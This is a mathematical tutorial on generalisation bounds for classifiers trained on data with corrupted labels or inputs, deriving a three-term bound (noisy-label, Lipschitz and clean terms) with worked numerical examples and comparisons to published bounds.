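# Generalisation bounds for models trained on corrupted data: the noisy-label, Lipschitz and clean terms

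## Risk, corrupted data and Lipschitz constants

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a trained model's error rate on new data, expressed in terms of quantities such as its error on the training data and the size of the training set. Standard bounds assume that training data and new data come from the same source. That assumption fails when some training labels are wrong or some inputs are damaged, whether through hurried annotators, automatic labelling, faulty sensors or, occasionally, deliberate tampering. A bound for corrupted data can have three parts. The noisy-label term is the model's error on the corrupted training set plus an allowance for the wrong labels. The Lipschitz term grows with how sharply the model's output can change when its input changes. The clean term depends on correctly labelled data that the learner never sees.

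### Clean and noisy risk

Take a classifier f, which assigns one of two labels to each input x (a photograph, say). A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores the prediction against a label y. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The clean distribution produces inputs with their correct labels, and the noisy distribution produces the corrupted examples that the learner actually receives. Averaging the loss in different ways gives four quantities:

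- R(f), the clean risk: the expected loss on the clean distribution.
- R̃(f), the noisy risk: the expected loss on the noisy distribution.
- R̃ₙ(f), the noisy training error: the average loss on the n corrupted training examples.
- Rₙ(f): the average loss on the same n examples before anything corrupted them.

The goal is to make R(f) small, but the learner can compute only R̃ₙ(f). The clean term is the difference R(f) − Rₙ(f), and the learner can observe neither R(f) nor Rₙ(f).

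Terminology varies. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses "risk" only for honest examples and calls R̃(f) the disagreement rate, a reminder that even a perfect classifier disagrees with wrong labels. The word "correct" also needs care. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) points out that the clean distribution may itself be uncertain, because some inputs have no single right label. Noise adds to that uncertainty.

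The example used throughout is a two-class problem with 50,000 training examples, in which a random process has flipped 20% of the labels, and a model with a true clean error of 3%. On fresh noisy examples, the model is right on 97% of inputs but disagrees with the label whenever it has been flipped, which contributes 0.97 × 0.2 = 19.4% to the error. On the other 3%, it disagrees whenever the label is intact, which contributes 0.03 × 0.8 = 2.4%. The noisy risk is therefore 21.8%, which is also the error that a test set with the same noise would show. In general, with flip rate ρ and clean risk R(f), the noisy risk is R̃(f) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R(f).

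The flip rate ρ is the probability that a label is flipped, while the corruption fraction α is the share of examples that are actually mislabelled. In the example, ρ = 0.2 gives 10,000 wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 89, so α and ρ are nearly equal. In a sample of 50, they could easily differ by several percentage points.

### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" covers

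Most bounds of this sort hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, where δ is the confidence parameter. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool that Diochnos also uses, illustrates this. For a classifier chosen before seeing the data, the average 0–1 loss on n independent examples differs from its expected value by ξ or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nξ²). Setting this equal to δ = 0.05 with n = 50,000 gives ξ ≈ 0.006. If the training set were redrawn many times, that classifier's noisy training error would be within 0.6 percentage points of 21.8% in at least 95% of the draws.

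The next prediction has a 3% chance of being wrong whatever δ is. Lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million makes the bound much more certain to hold, but widens the allowance only from 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points.

The phrase "before seeing the data" matters because training picks a classifier using the same examples that the average runs over. A network that interpolates (fits every training label, including the wrong ones) has a noisy training error of 0, far below its noisy risk. The classical remedy is uniform convergence. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines this as the property that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the gap between empirical error and true risk is at most ε for every classifier in the class at once. The bound then holds for whichever classifier training returns.

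Papers differ in what they treat as random. Diochnos's definition includes any randomness inside the learning algorithm. *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* (2026) gives a bound in which the noisy examples are fixed and the probability is only over the draw of the clean ones. Two bounds with the same δ can therefore give different guarantees.

### Kinds of corruption

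Uniform flips are the mildest case. Each label flips independently with the same probability ρ < 1/2. At ρ = 1/2, the labels would carry no information. The running example has this kind of noise.

Under class-conditional noise, the flip rate depends on the true class but not on the input. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, describe a learner who wants to diagnose as well as an expert but has only the records of the expert's apprentice. Suppose the apprentice misses a disease in 30% of the patients who have it and wrongly diagnoses it in 5% of those who do not. If half the patients have the disease, the expected corruption fraction is 17.5%, but a learner who assumed a uniform 17.5% would misjudge the flip rate in both classes. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) analysed training under such noise. Diochnos notes that the two rates are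 usually required to sum to less than 1, so one of them may exceed 1/2.

Instance-dependent noise lets the rate also vary with the input. For example, annotators might mislabel 1% of sharp photographs and 40% of blurred ones. A common restriction, Massart noise, keeps the rate at every input below some ceiling under 1/2. Without such a restriction, the damage can be irreparable. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, compare two inputs that certainly belong to class 2 in a three-class problem. At the first, the noisy label is class 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the most common noisy label is still correct, and more data makes this clearer. At the second, the noisy label is always class 3, so more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

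All these processes leave the inputs unchanged. Corruption can instead change the inputs and keep the labels, as when a sensor fault darkens some photographs of dogs that are still labelled "dog". The noisy distribution then differs from the clean one in its inputs. Much label-noise theory excludes such differences, and van Rooyen and Williamson exclude both this case and instance-dependent noise.

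When an adversary corrupts the data, the attainable error depends heavily on who picks the examples to corrupt. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) contrast a malicious adversary, who may replace a random subset of the examples with anything, with a nasty adversary, who sees the whole data set before choosing which examples to replace. They cite the lowest worst-case error that a deterministic rule can reach at noise rate η: η/(1 − η) against malicious noise and 2η against nasty noise. At the running example's noise rate of 20%, these errors are 25% and 40%. With uniform flips at 20%, the attainable error goes to zero as the sample grows, provided the class of models contains a perfect classifier.

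Diochnos prefers the term "poisoning" to "noise" when the adversary has a budget and chooses which examples to corrupt. Changing labels alone can do serious harm if the adversary can concentrate the changes. In Diochnos's example, the learner assigns one label to each of many groups of inputs by majority, and the adversary uses the whole budget to reverse the majority in selected groups. A budget slightly above ε/2 then forces a clean error of at least ε. In the running example, an adversary with 10,000 flips could reverse the majority in groups that hold almost 20,000 examples, nearly 40% of the data. Diochnos also shows that when the examples are picked at random and the adversary decides only what label each of them gets, minimising training error needs no more data than it does under uniform flips.

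*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a version for real-valued labels that is convenient in proofs. After seeing all n inputs, the adversary shifts the labels of up to m of them, each by a bounded amount. A bound that holds against this adversary covers any pattern of up to m bounded label errors, so it has to be looser than one that assumes random flips.

### Three Lipschitz constants

A function g is Lipschitz with constant K if ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for every pair of points u and v. The Lipschitz constant of g is the smallest such K, which for 3x is 3. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because it steepens without limit, but between −1 and 1 its constant is 2. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, collect two facts that nearly every derivation uses. For a differentiable real-valued function on a convex domain,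 the constant equals the largest norm of the gradient. When one function is applied to the output of another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. They also correct values in the literature, giving 1/4 for the sigmoid function and 1/2 for the softmax, where earlier papers gave 1 for each. A bound that uses too large a constant is still true, but it is looser than necessary.

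"The Lipschitz constant" in a paper on generalisation may refer to any of three numbers. A linear model shows how they differ. Let f(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length 5 and the inputs have length at most 10, and let the loss be the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), where y is −1 or 1.

| Function | With respect to | Value for the linear model | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Prediction | 1 | Passing from the complexity of the models to that of their losses |
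| Network | Input | 5, the length of w | The Lipschitz term |
| Loss | Weights | 10, the greatest input length | Bounds for particular training algorithms |

The Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the prediction depends only on the loss function, and authors usually arrange for it to be 1. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (2019) assumes a loss between 0 and 1 that is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction. *Meta Transition Adaptation for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is 1-Lipschitz in each of the network's raw output scores. Cross-entropy has no finite Lipschitz constant in the predicted probabilities, because the logarithm becomes infinitely steep at zero. The 0–1 loss jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant either. A derivation that ends in an error rate,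 like the 3% in the running example, therefore has to use a continuous loss that is never smaller than the 0–1 loss.

The Lipschitz term should use the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input. This constant depends on the trained weights, and measuring it for a large network is a separate problem. If it equals L and a fault moves an input by at most r, the output moves by at most L·r. Since the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the output, the loss at a fixed label also changes by at most L·r.

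The Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the weights behaves quite differently from the constant with respect to the input. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) explains that bounds based on the weight constant cannot account for the effects of label corruption, because this constant is a maximum over all possible weights and data points and is therefore the same whether a network is trained on true or corrupted labels. In the linear model, fitting wrong labels might increase the length of w from 5 to 50, but the 10 in the table would stay the same. According to the same paper, the constant with respect to the input can capture the effect "to some degree".

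### Rademacher complexity and the random-label experiment

Uniform convergence needs some measure of how flexible a class of models is. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Take n inputs, toss a fair coin for each to get a sign σᵢ = ±1, and find the function h in the class H whose outputs agree best with the signs. Averaged over the tosses, this gives

ℜₙ(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

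If H contains a single function, the complexity is 0, because h cannot be chosen to fit the signs and they average out. If H can produce every labelling of the n inputs with −1 and 1, some h always matches the signs exactly, and the complexity is 1. A class containing one function and its negative has a complexity of about 0.0036 at n = 50,000.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in terms of this quantity. For the 0–1 loss, the usual form adds ℜₙ(H) and a small term that depends on δ to the training error. A complexity of 1 therefore makes the bound vacuous, since it allows an error rate of 100% or more. Complexities from different papers may not be directly comparable, because some papers, such as *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014), use 2/n where the formula above has 1/n, which doubles the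 value.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that this worry applies in practice. The experiments replaced all the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on the result with unchanged settings. An Inception network reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, about chance level. Trained on the true labels, the same architecture also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. Neither run used weight decay or data augmentation. On ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The paper also constructs a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labelling of n inputs with d features. For the running example, that is 100,000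 weights plus the number of features, which was small even by 2016 standards.

So a low training error alone proves nothing about test error, and the Rademacher complexity of such a class of networks is close to 1. Zhang and colleagues also tested intermediate levels of corruption. The networks still fitted every training label, but test error rose steadily with the level of corruption. They replaced each label, with probability p, by a class drawn uniformly at random, which is sometimes the right class, so their corruption level p is higher than the flip rate. With ten classes, p = 0.2 makes 18% of the labels wrong. With two classes, it would take p = 0.4 to match the 20% of the running example.

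Sterkenburg and colleagues describe bounds based on the whole class of models as vacuous for modern networks. They object that many newer explanations appeal to a "simple" property of the individual trained network, such as a low norm, without a theorem that links the property to generalisation. This objection applies less to a bound with a Lipschitz term, because the bound comes with a theorem and because the Lipschitz constant with respect to the input can differ between two networks that both have zero training error. Whether the bound is small enough to be useful depends on how the three terms combine.

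## Deriving the three-term bound step by step

The derivation begins with an identity that holds for any classifier f:

R(f) = R̃ₙ(f) + [Rₙ(f) − R̃ₙ(f)] + [R(f) − Rₙ(f)].

The difference Rₙ(f) − R̃ₙ(f) compares the unseen clean version of the training set with the corrupted one, and R(f) − Rₙ(f) is the clean term. The derivation bounds each difference from above.

This requires a suitable loss, such as the ramp loss. Let the network output a real-valued score f(x) whose sign is the predicted label, and let y be −1 or 1. The margin y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. The ramp loss equals 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. It lies between 0 and 1, is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, and has Lipschitz constant 1/γ with respect to the score. From here on, R, Rₙ and R̃ₙ are averages of a loss of this kind. Let λ be the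 Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the score, and L that of the network with respect to its input.

### Comparing the training set with its clean version

Write (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the i-th clean example and (x̃ᵢ, ỹᵢ) for what the learner receives. The difference in loss between them splits into a change of input and a change of label:

ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), ỹᵢ) = [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), yᵢ)] + [ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), yᵢ) − ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), ỹᵢ)].

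When only the input changes, the loss moves by at most λL‖xᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖, the product of the two Lipschitz constants and the shift. When only the label changes, the loss moves by at most 1, because it lies between 0 and 1. If the label is intact, the second bracket is zero. Let Δ be the mean input shift, (1/n) Σ‖xᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖, and let α be the share of examples with a wrong label. Averaging over the n examples gives Rₙ(f) − R̃ₙ(f) ≤ α + λLΔ, and therefore

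R(f) ≤ R̃ₙ(f) + α + λLΔ + [R(f) − Rₙ(f)].

The noisy-label term is R̃ₙ(f) + α, the Lipschitz term is λLΔ, and the last bracket is still the clean term. The derivation so far doesn't involve probability, so the inequality holds for every network and every training set, whatever caused the corruption. An example with a damaged input and a correct label adds only to Δ. If the fault replaced the input altogether, the distance ‖xᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖ may be very large, in which case counting the example in α gives a tighter bound, since no example can add more than 1 to the total.

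The limit of 1 per wrong label depends on the loss. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) uses a general constant C for the most that flipping a label can change the loss. C is 1 for the 0–1 loss, but for the squared and logistic losses it is finite only if the inputs and models are suitably limited. Flipping the label changes the logistic loss by exactly the size of the score. The linear model in the previous section, with a weight vector of length 5 and inputs of length up to 10, can produce scores as large as 50. At a corruption fraction of 20%, the allowance would be 0.2 × 50 = 10, while guessing at random gives a logistic loss of only 0.69.

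Adding the whole of α is hard to improve on against an adversary. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) takes the same step in a proof about adversarial noise, where the adversary corrupts a share η of a clean sample and the error on the corrupted part counts as 1. Suppose that only labels are corrupted and that the model class contains a classifier that gets every clean label right with a margin of at least γ. That classifier has a noisy training error of exactly α, so a learner that minimises noisy training error reaches α or less, and the bound becomes 2α plus the clean term. The 2α matches the 2η limit for deterministic classifiers under nasty noise, and Blanc reports that this limit holds even if the adversary changes only labels.

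In the worst case behind this limit, suppose η = 20%, a single input makes up 40% of the data, and the adversary flips half of its labels. The labels for that input are then evenly split, so whichever one the learner picks may be wrong on the whole 40%. Blanc also shows that a learner can reduce the error to about η by randomising its predictions, and that a deterministic classifier can do about as well when no input is this common. An allowance smaller than α requires an assumption about how the labels were corrupted, such as independent flips at a known rate.

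### Bounding the clean term

Training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the clean term needs a uniform bound, which covers every network that training could have returned. Let F be the class of these networks, and let G be the largest value of R(f) − Rₙ(f) over all f in F.

The first step shows that G is rarely far above its mean. Replacing one clean example changes Rₙ(f) by at most 1/n for every f, so it changes G by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity with this property, then implies that G exceeds its mean by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ.

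The second step bounds the mean of G by introducing another clean sample of the same size and replacing R(f) with the average loss on it. Both samples come from the same distribution, so exchanging their i-th examples does not affect the mean. Deciding each exchange by a coin toss puts a random sign in front of each difference in loss. The signed sum then splits into two parts, one for each sample, and each part contributes at most one Rademacher complexity. The mean of G is therefore at most 2ℜₙ(ℓ∘F), where ℓ∘F is the class of losses that the networks in F produce.

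The complexity of the losses is awkward to compute, so a contraction lemma replaces it with the complexity of the networks themselves:

ℜₙ(ℓ∘F) ≤ λ·ℜₙ(F).

A loss with a small slope shrinks the differences between networks, which leaves less variation to match the random signs. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) attributes the lemma to Ledoux and Talagrand and credits Bartlett and Mendelson with popularising it in learning theory. For K classes and K scores, the version in *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies λ by √K, or about 3.2 for ten classes.

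Putting the pieces together, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the clean examples, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̃ₙ(f) + α + λLΔ + 2λℜₙ(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here ℜₙ(F) is an average over both possible samples and coin tosses. Some papers instead compute the complexity from the one sample at hand, averaging only over coin tosses, which changes the last term to 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

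This holds for a model trained on corrupted data, even though the probability is over clean examples that the learner never saw, because the draw of those examples is the only random event in the argument. If the draw is good, the gap between R(f) and Rₙ(f) is small for every network in F at once. The corruption may then depend on the clean examples in any way, and training may depend on the corruption in any way, but the result is still a network in F. The bound therefore covers even a nasty adversary. Blanc also compares the corrupted sample with the clean one before passing to the distribution.

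### The second appearance of the Lipschitz constant

The network's Lipschitz constant appears explicitly in λLΔ and also affects ℜₙ(F), because a class that allows steeper functions can fit random signs better. Luo and colleagues also conclude from the contraction lemma that the Lipschitz constant controls the generalisation bound even when the inputs are uncorrupted.

For linear models with weight vectors of length at most L, the best match to the signs σᵢ is L times the length of the vector (1/n) Σ σᵢxᵢ. If the inputs have length at most B, the average length of this vector over the random signs is at most B/√n, so ℜₙ(F) ≤ LB/√n. With L = 5, B = 10 and n = 50,000, the bound is about 0.22.

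The class of all L-Lipschitz functions is far larger. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) shows that on a ball in d dimensions, with d at least 3, its complexity is at most of order L/n^(1/d). Halving that limit takes 2^d times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much for inputs with ten features. A bound based only on a network's Lipschitz constant therefore improves very slowly with more data.

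With label noise only, Δ = 0 and the Lipschitz term disappears, so L affects the bound only through ℜₙ(F). If the inputs are damaged, L also affects it through the Lipschitz term. *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives a single inequality for the squared loss in which L both multiplies the size of an input perturbation and defines the function class whose complexity appears in the bound.

A Lipschitz constant L is hard to interpret without a margin γ. Multiplying a network's output by ten makes L ten times larger but changes none of the predictions. The margins also grow tenfold, so γ can be ten times larger and λ ten times smaller. Only the product λL = L/γ is meaningful, because this rescaling leaves it unchanged.

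### Working the example

The running example has label noise only, so Δ = 0. Suppose that the model with a 3% clean error has memorised none of the wrong labels, so that its noisy training error is close to its noisy risk of 0.218. Suppose also that every score is at least γ from zero, which makes the ramp loss equal to the 0–1 loss. With α = 0.2, the noisy-label term is 0.418. At δ = 0.05, the sampling term √(ln 20/100,000) is 0.0055. The bound is therefore

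R(f) ≤ 0.418 + 0.0055 + 2λℜₙ(F).

Even before adding the complexity, this is about fourteen times the true error of 0.03. The bound counts the wrong labels twice, because they already contribute 0.194 to the noisy training error and α adds another 0.2. Correcting the labels would lower the model's average loss by 0.188, whereas the bound allows for a rise of 0.2.

The learner does not observe α either. If it knows that the flips are independent with ρ = 0.2, it can use Hoeffding's inequality to conclude that α is below 0.2055, with a further 5% chance of failure.

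For the linear model with γ = 1, and hence λ = 1, the complexity adds 2 × 0.22 = 0.44, which brings the bound to 0.87. This is not vacuous, but it is worse than the 0.5 that tossing a coin would guarantee. If a sensor fault also moves one input in ten by a distance of 0.2, then Δ = 0.02 and the Lipschitz term is 1 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, the same amount that 5,000 more wrong labels would add to α.

A network that interpolates has a noisy training error of 0, so its noisy-label term falls from 0.418 to 0.2. But F must now contain a network that fits all 50,000 labels, including the 10,000 wrong ones, and the random-label experiments indicated that the Rademacher complexity of such a class is close to 1. Even the sharper form for the 0–1 loss, which adds ℜₙ(F) only once, gives a bound of about 1.2. This is vacuous, and it is the same whether the network's clean error is 3% or 30%.

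Restricting F to networks with a small Lipschitz constant does not avoid the penalty. If two inputs are a distance r apart and the network fits opposite labels on them with margin γ, its score changes by at least 2γ between them. Its Lipschitz constant L is therefore at least 2γ/r, and λL is at least 2/r. Random flips give opposite labels to many pairs of similar photographs, for which r is small and 2/r is large.

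Two theorems describe this effect more generally. For labels between −1 and 1 and the squared loss, Wu and colleagues prove that a network with p weights of bounded size can bring its training error ε below the noise level only if its Lipschitz constant is at least of order ε√(n/p). The constants are weak. With 50,000 examples and 100,000 weights, the guaranteed minimum is below 0.02, so the theorem shows the direction of the effect but gives little idea of its size. Madhow and Wang bound the error of networks that use extra width to memorise m corrupted labels, and find an extra term proportional to m/n. This ratio is the fraction of corrupted labels, which interpolation moves from the training error to the complexity term.

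### Mistakes to look for in a derivation

A common mistake is to put a 0–1 error rate into a formula that contains a Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that non-trivial classifiers are discontinuous by design, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant. If a damaged input moves a score from 0.001 to −0.001, the 0–1 loss can jump by 1, however small L is. The α step works with the 0–1 loss because it needs only a loss between 0 and 1, but the input step and the contraction lemma both need a ramp or other margin loss. The training error in the bound must therefore be the average of that margin loss, which also penalises correct predictions with margins below γ.

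A loss that is Lipschitz but unbounded causes a different problem. *Rademacher Meets Colors* (2025) lists the logistic loss and cross-entropy after a softmax among the losses to which contraction applies, but neither stays below 1. Lederer (2020), in *Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning*, notes that the classical bound of Bartlett and Mendelson requires a loss between 0 and 1, and proves a version without that restriction. However, its sampling term is larger, at 236λ(w + s)/(δ√n), where w measures the spread of the functions in the class and s the size of the noise. At n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 21λ(w + s), compared with 0.0055 for a bounded loss.

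Another mistake is to define F after training. Suppose someone measures L = 12.3 on the finished network and inserts the complexity of the class with L ≤ 12.3. That class depends on the data, so the probability statement no longer applies. A union bound solves this. Before training, we fix classes with L at most 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and give the k-th class a failure probability of δ/2ᵏ. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and we can use the complexity of the smallest class that contains the network. Here that is the fifth class, with L ≤ 16, and the sampling term rises from 0.0055 to 0.0080. The Lipschitz term λLΔ can still use L = 12.3, because that step holds deterministically for every network. A margin γ chosen after training also needs a union bound.

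The clean examples must be independent draws, although the corruption can follow any pattern. If the 50,000 photographs are really 5,000 unrelated scenes with ten nearly identical frames each, only whole scenes can be exchanged between two samples, so the effective n is 5,000 and the sampling term grows to 0.017. Liu and colleagues treat sequences in which dependence fades with distance. Their bound includes an extra term for the remaining dependence, which is zero when the data are independent.

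### How published bounds group the terms

Published bounds group the same components in different ways, often because they were derived for another purpose. Two examples follow.

*CLIPCleaner* (Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2024) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to select correctly labelled images. Like the derivation above, the paper's derivation compares the loss on noisy captions with the loss on the same images with clean captions, then passes to the clean distribution. Because captions can vary by degrees, the comparison gives a Lipschitz constant times the mean caption shift, with no α. For a classifier trained on noisy labels, the paper replaces the caption shift with a label-noise term but gives no formula for it. The paper concludes that label noise harms such a classifier but not CLIP used directly. In its experiments, CLIP became better than the classifier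 at identifying clean labels as noise increased.

The derivation is weaker as a numerical guarantee. It omits a factor λ from the complexity of the models, which is correct only if λ is at most 1. CLIP's loss for one image also depends on the other captions in the training set, so the losses are not independent even if the image–caption pairs are. Feng and colleagues say they want to support an intuition and are not aiming for tight bounds.

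Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) derive their bound differently in *Safeguarded Dynamic Label Regression for Generalized Noisy Supervision*. Their method repeatedly guesses the true labels and trains on the guesses. The bound first relates the loss on the sample with guessed labels to the expected loss on the distribution of such examples, then relates that to the expected loss on the clean distribution. The second step adds a "domain gap", the largest difference, over all models in the class, between the expected loss under the true labels and under the guessed ones. The gap is zero if every guess is right.

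In the table, M is the largest value that the loss can take.

| Bound | Cost of corruption | Complexity | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation above | α + λLΔ, measured on the training set | 2λℜₙ(F) | √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) |
| Feng and colleagues, for captions | Lipschitz constant of the loss × mean caption shift, measured on the training set | 2 × complexity of the image and text encoders | M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) |
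| Yao and colleagues | Domain gap, measured on the distribution | Complexity of losses over pairs of labelling function and classifier | 3M√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) |

The order of the steps affects which kinds of corruption the bound covers. If the derivation compares the clean and corrupted training sets first, the corruption can follow any pattern, provided the clean examples are independent. If it moves to the noisy distribution first, the noisy examples must be independent draws from some distribution, and an adversary who inspects the whole data set can violate that assumption. But this second order can use exact relations between noisy and clean risk when the noise process is known.

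The factor M can dominate the bound. Yao and colleagues use cross-entropy with predicted probabilities kept between 10⁻²⁰ and 1 − 10⁻²⁰, so M is about 46. At n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.84, which exceeds the loss of 0.69 for a two-class classifier that always gives each class probability 0.5. Dividing the loss by 46 to bring it into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't change this comparison, because the sampling term falls to 0.018 and the classifier's loss falls to 0.015.

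*Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (2026) bounds the gap between its clean and noisy risks by twice a distance between the clean and noisy label distributions, plus α. In this bound, α is the share of noisy examples below a margin threshold and is unrelated to the corruption fraction. The distance is 0.2 in the running example.

Some bounds for noisy labels have no term for the effect of corruption. The main theorem of Liu and colleagues separates statistical error, which comes from the finite sample, from approximation error, which comes from the limits of the network class. It bounds the noisy risk of a model trained on noisy labels and the clean risk of a model trained on clean labels, each relative to the true classifier. Bounding the clean risk of a model trained on noisy labels would still require an extra term, such as α or the domain gap.

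## Handling the noisy-label term

The noisy-label term, 0.418 in the running example, can shrink only if we assume something about how the labels went wrong. Any such assumption either adds sampling error or harms the result if it is false.

### Counting only the untouched examples

Suppose the corruption hit examples at random, so that the m = (1 − α)n untouched examples are a fair sample of the clean distribution. Because losses are never negative, the total loss on these examples is at most n·R̃ₙ(f), the total over the whole training set. Their average loss is therefore at most R̃ₙ(f)/(1 − α). Applying the uniform bound from the previous section to the untouched examples gives

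R(f) ≤ R̃ₙ(f)/(1 − α) + 2λℜₘ(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

In the running example, the first term is 0.218/0.8 = 0.273. Calculating it requires knowing how many examples are untouched, but not which ones. The new term is smaller than R̃ₙ(f) + α whenever the noisy training error is below 1 − α. However, the sample shrinks from 50,000 to 40,000, which raises the other two terms by about 12%. The NCSAM bound for sharpness-aware training uses the same argument.

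Assuming that the correctly labelled records are a fair sample of all cases is a strong assumption, and even class-conditional noise can violate it. In the earlier example, the expert's apprentice misses 30% of sick patients and wrongly diagnoses 5% of healthy ones. Sick patients then make up half of all cases but only 42% of the correctly labelled records.

The argument can fail badly when annotators mislabel hard inputs more often, and *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* gives blurred images as a typical case. Suppose a quarter of the photographs are blurred, and annotators mislabel 80% of those and none of the sharp ones, so α is still 20%. A classifier that learns the most common label for each kind of photograph is wrong on every blurred one, so its clean error is 25%. Its noisy training error is only 5%, because it disagrees only with the correct labels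 on the blurred photographs. The subset formula gives 5%/0.8 = 6.25%, a quarter of the clean error, while the crude allowance gives 5% + 20% = 25%, which equals the clean error.

### A known flip rate

The subset argument does not account for the fact that a good classifier disagrees with nearly all wrong labels. If every label flips independently with a known probability ρ, the earlier relation R̃(f) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R(f) accounts for this exactly. Solving for the clean risk gives R(f) = (R̃(f) − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ), which in the running example is (0.218 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.03. For the ramp loss, the losses under the two possible labels add to at least 1, so the formula gives an upper bound on R(f) instead of its exact value.

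Dividing by 1 − 2ρ also magnifies any sampling error in the noisy risk. For a classifier chosen in advance, the allowance at δ = 0.05 grows from 0.0055 to 0.0091. At a flip rate of 45%, it would grow tenfold to 0.055, nearly twice the error we are trying to measure. For a trained classifier, the complexity term is also divided by 1 − 2ρ. The table shows the effect on the linear model from the previous section.

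| Assumption | Noisy-label term | Complexity term | Sampling term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only α = 0.2 | 0.418 | 0.447 | 0.006 | 0.87 |
| Untouched examples are a fair sample | 0.273 | 0.500 | 0.006 | 0.78 |
| Independent flips with ρ = 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.745 | 0.009 | 0.78 |

At this sample size, knowing the flip rate does not improve the bound over the subset argument, because it increases the complexity term by as much as it reduces the noisy-label term. With 5 million examples, the three bounds would be 0.46, 0.32 and 0.11, and the stronger assumption that the flip rate is known would be well worth making.

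The formula is also sensitive to the flip rate ρ. If the true rate is 20% but we assume 19%, the estimated clean error is 4.5% instead of 3%. If we assume 21%, it is 1.4%. If we assume 22%, it is negative, which shows that the assumed rate is wrong.

### Correcting the loss for unequal flip rates

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, extend this idea to class-conditional noise and build it into training. Let ρ₊ be the probability that a true label of +1 flips, and ρ₋ the same for −1. They look for a corrected loss ℓ̃ whose average over the noisy label equals the ordinary loss on the true label, for every score t:

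(1 − ρ₊)ℓ̃(t, +1) + ρ₊ℓ̃(t, −1) = ℓ(t, +1)
ρ₋ℓ̃(t, +1) + (1 − ρ₋)ℓ̃(t, −1) = ℓ(t, −1).

These are two linear equations in two unknowns, and they have a unique solution as long as ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1. Writing ρ_y for the flip rate of label y, the solution is

ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − ρ₋y)ℓ(t, y) − ρ_y ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

where ρ₋y is the flip rate of the opposite label. With the 0–1 loss and 20% symmetric noise, agreeing with a noisy label costs −1/3 and disagreeing costs 4/3. The running example's model agrees with 78.2% of noisy labels, so its average corrected loss is 0.782 × (−1/3) + 0.218 × (4/3) = 0.03, the clean error again.

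The division steepens the loss. If the original loss has Lipschitz constant λ with respect to the score, the corrected loss has a constant λ_ρ of at most 2λ/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). When the two rates are equal, the 2 is unnecessary and the factor is 1/(1 − 2ρ), or 1.67 at 20% noise and 10 at 45%. For the classifier f̂ that minimises the average corrected loss, Natarajan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

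R(f̂) ≤ min over f in F of R(f) + 4λ_ρℜₙ(F) + 2√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

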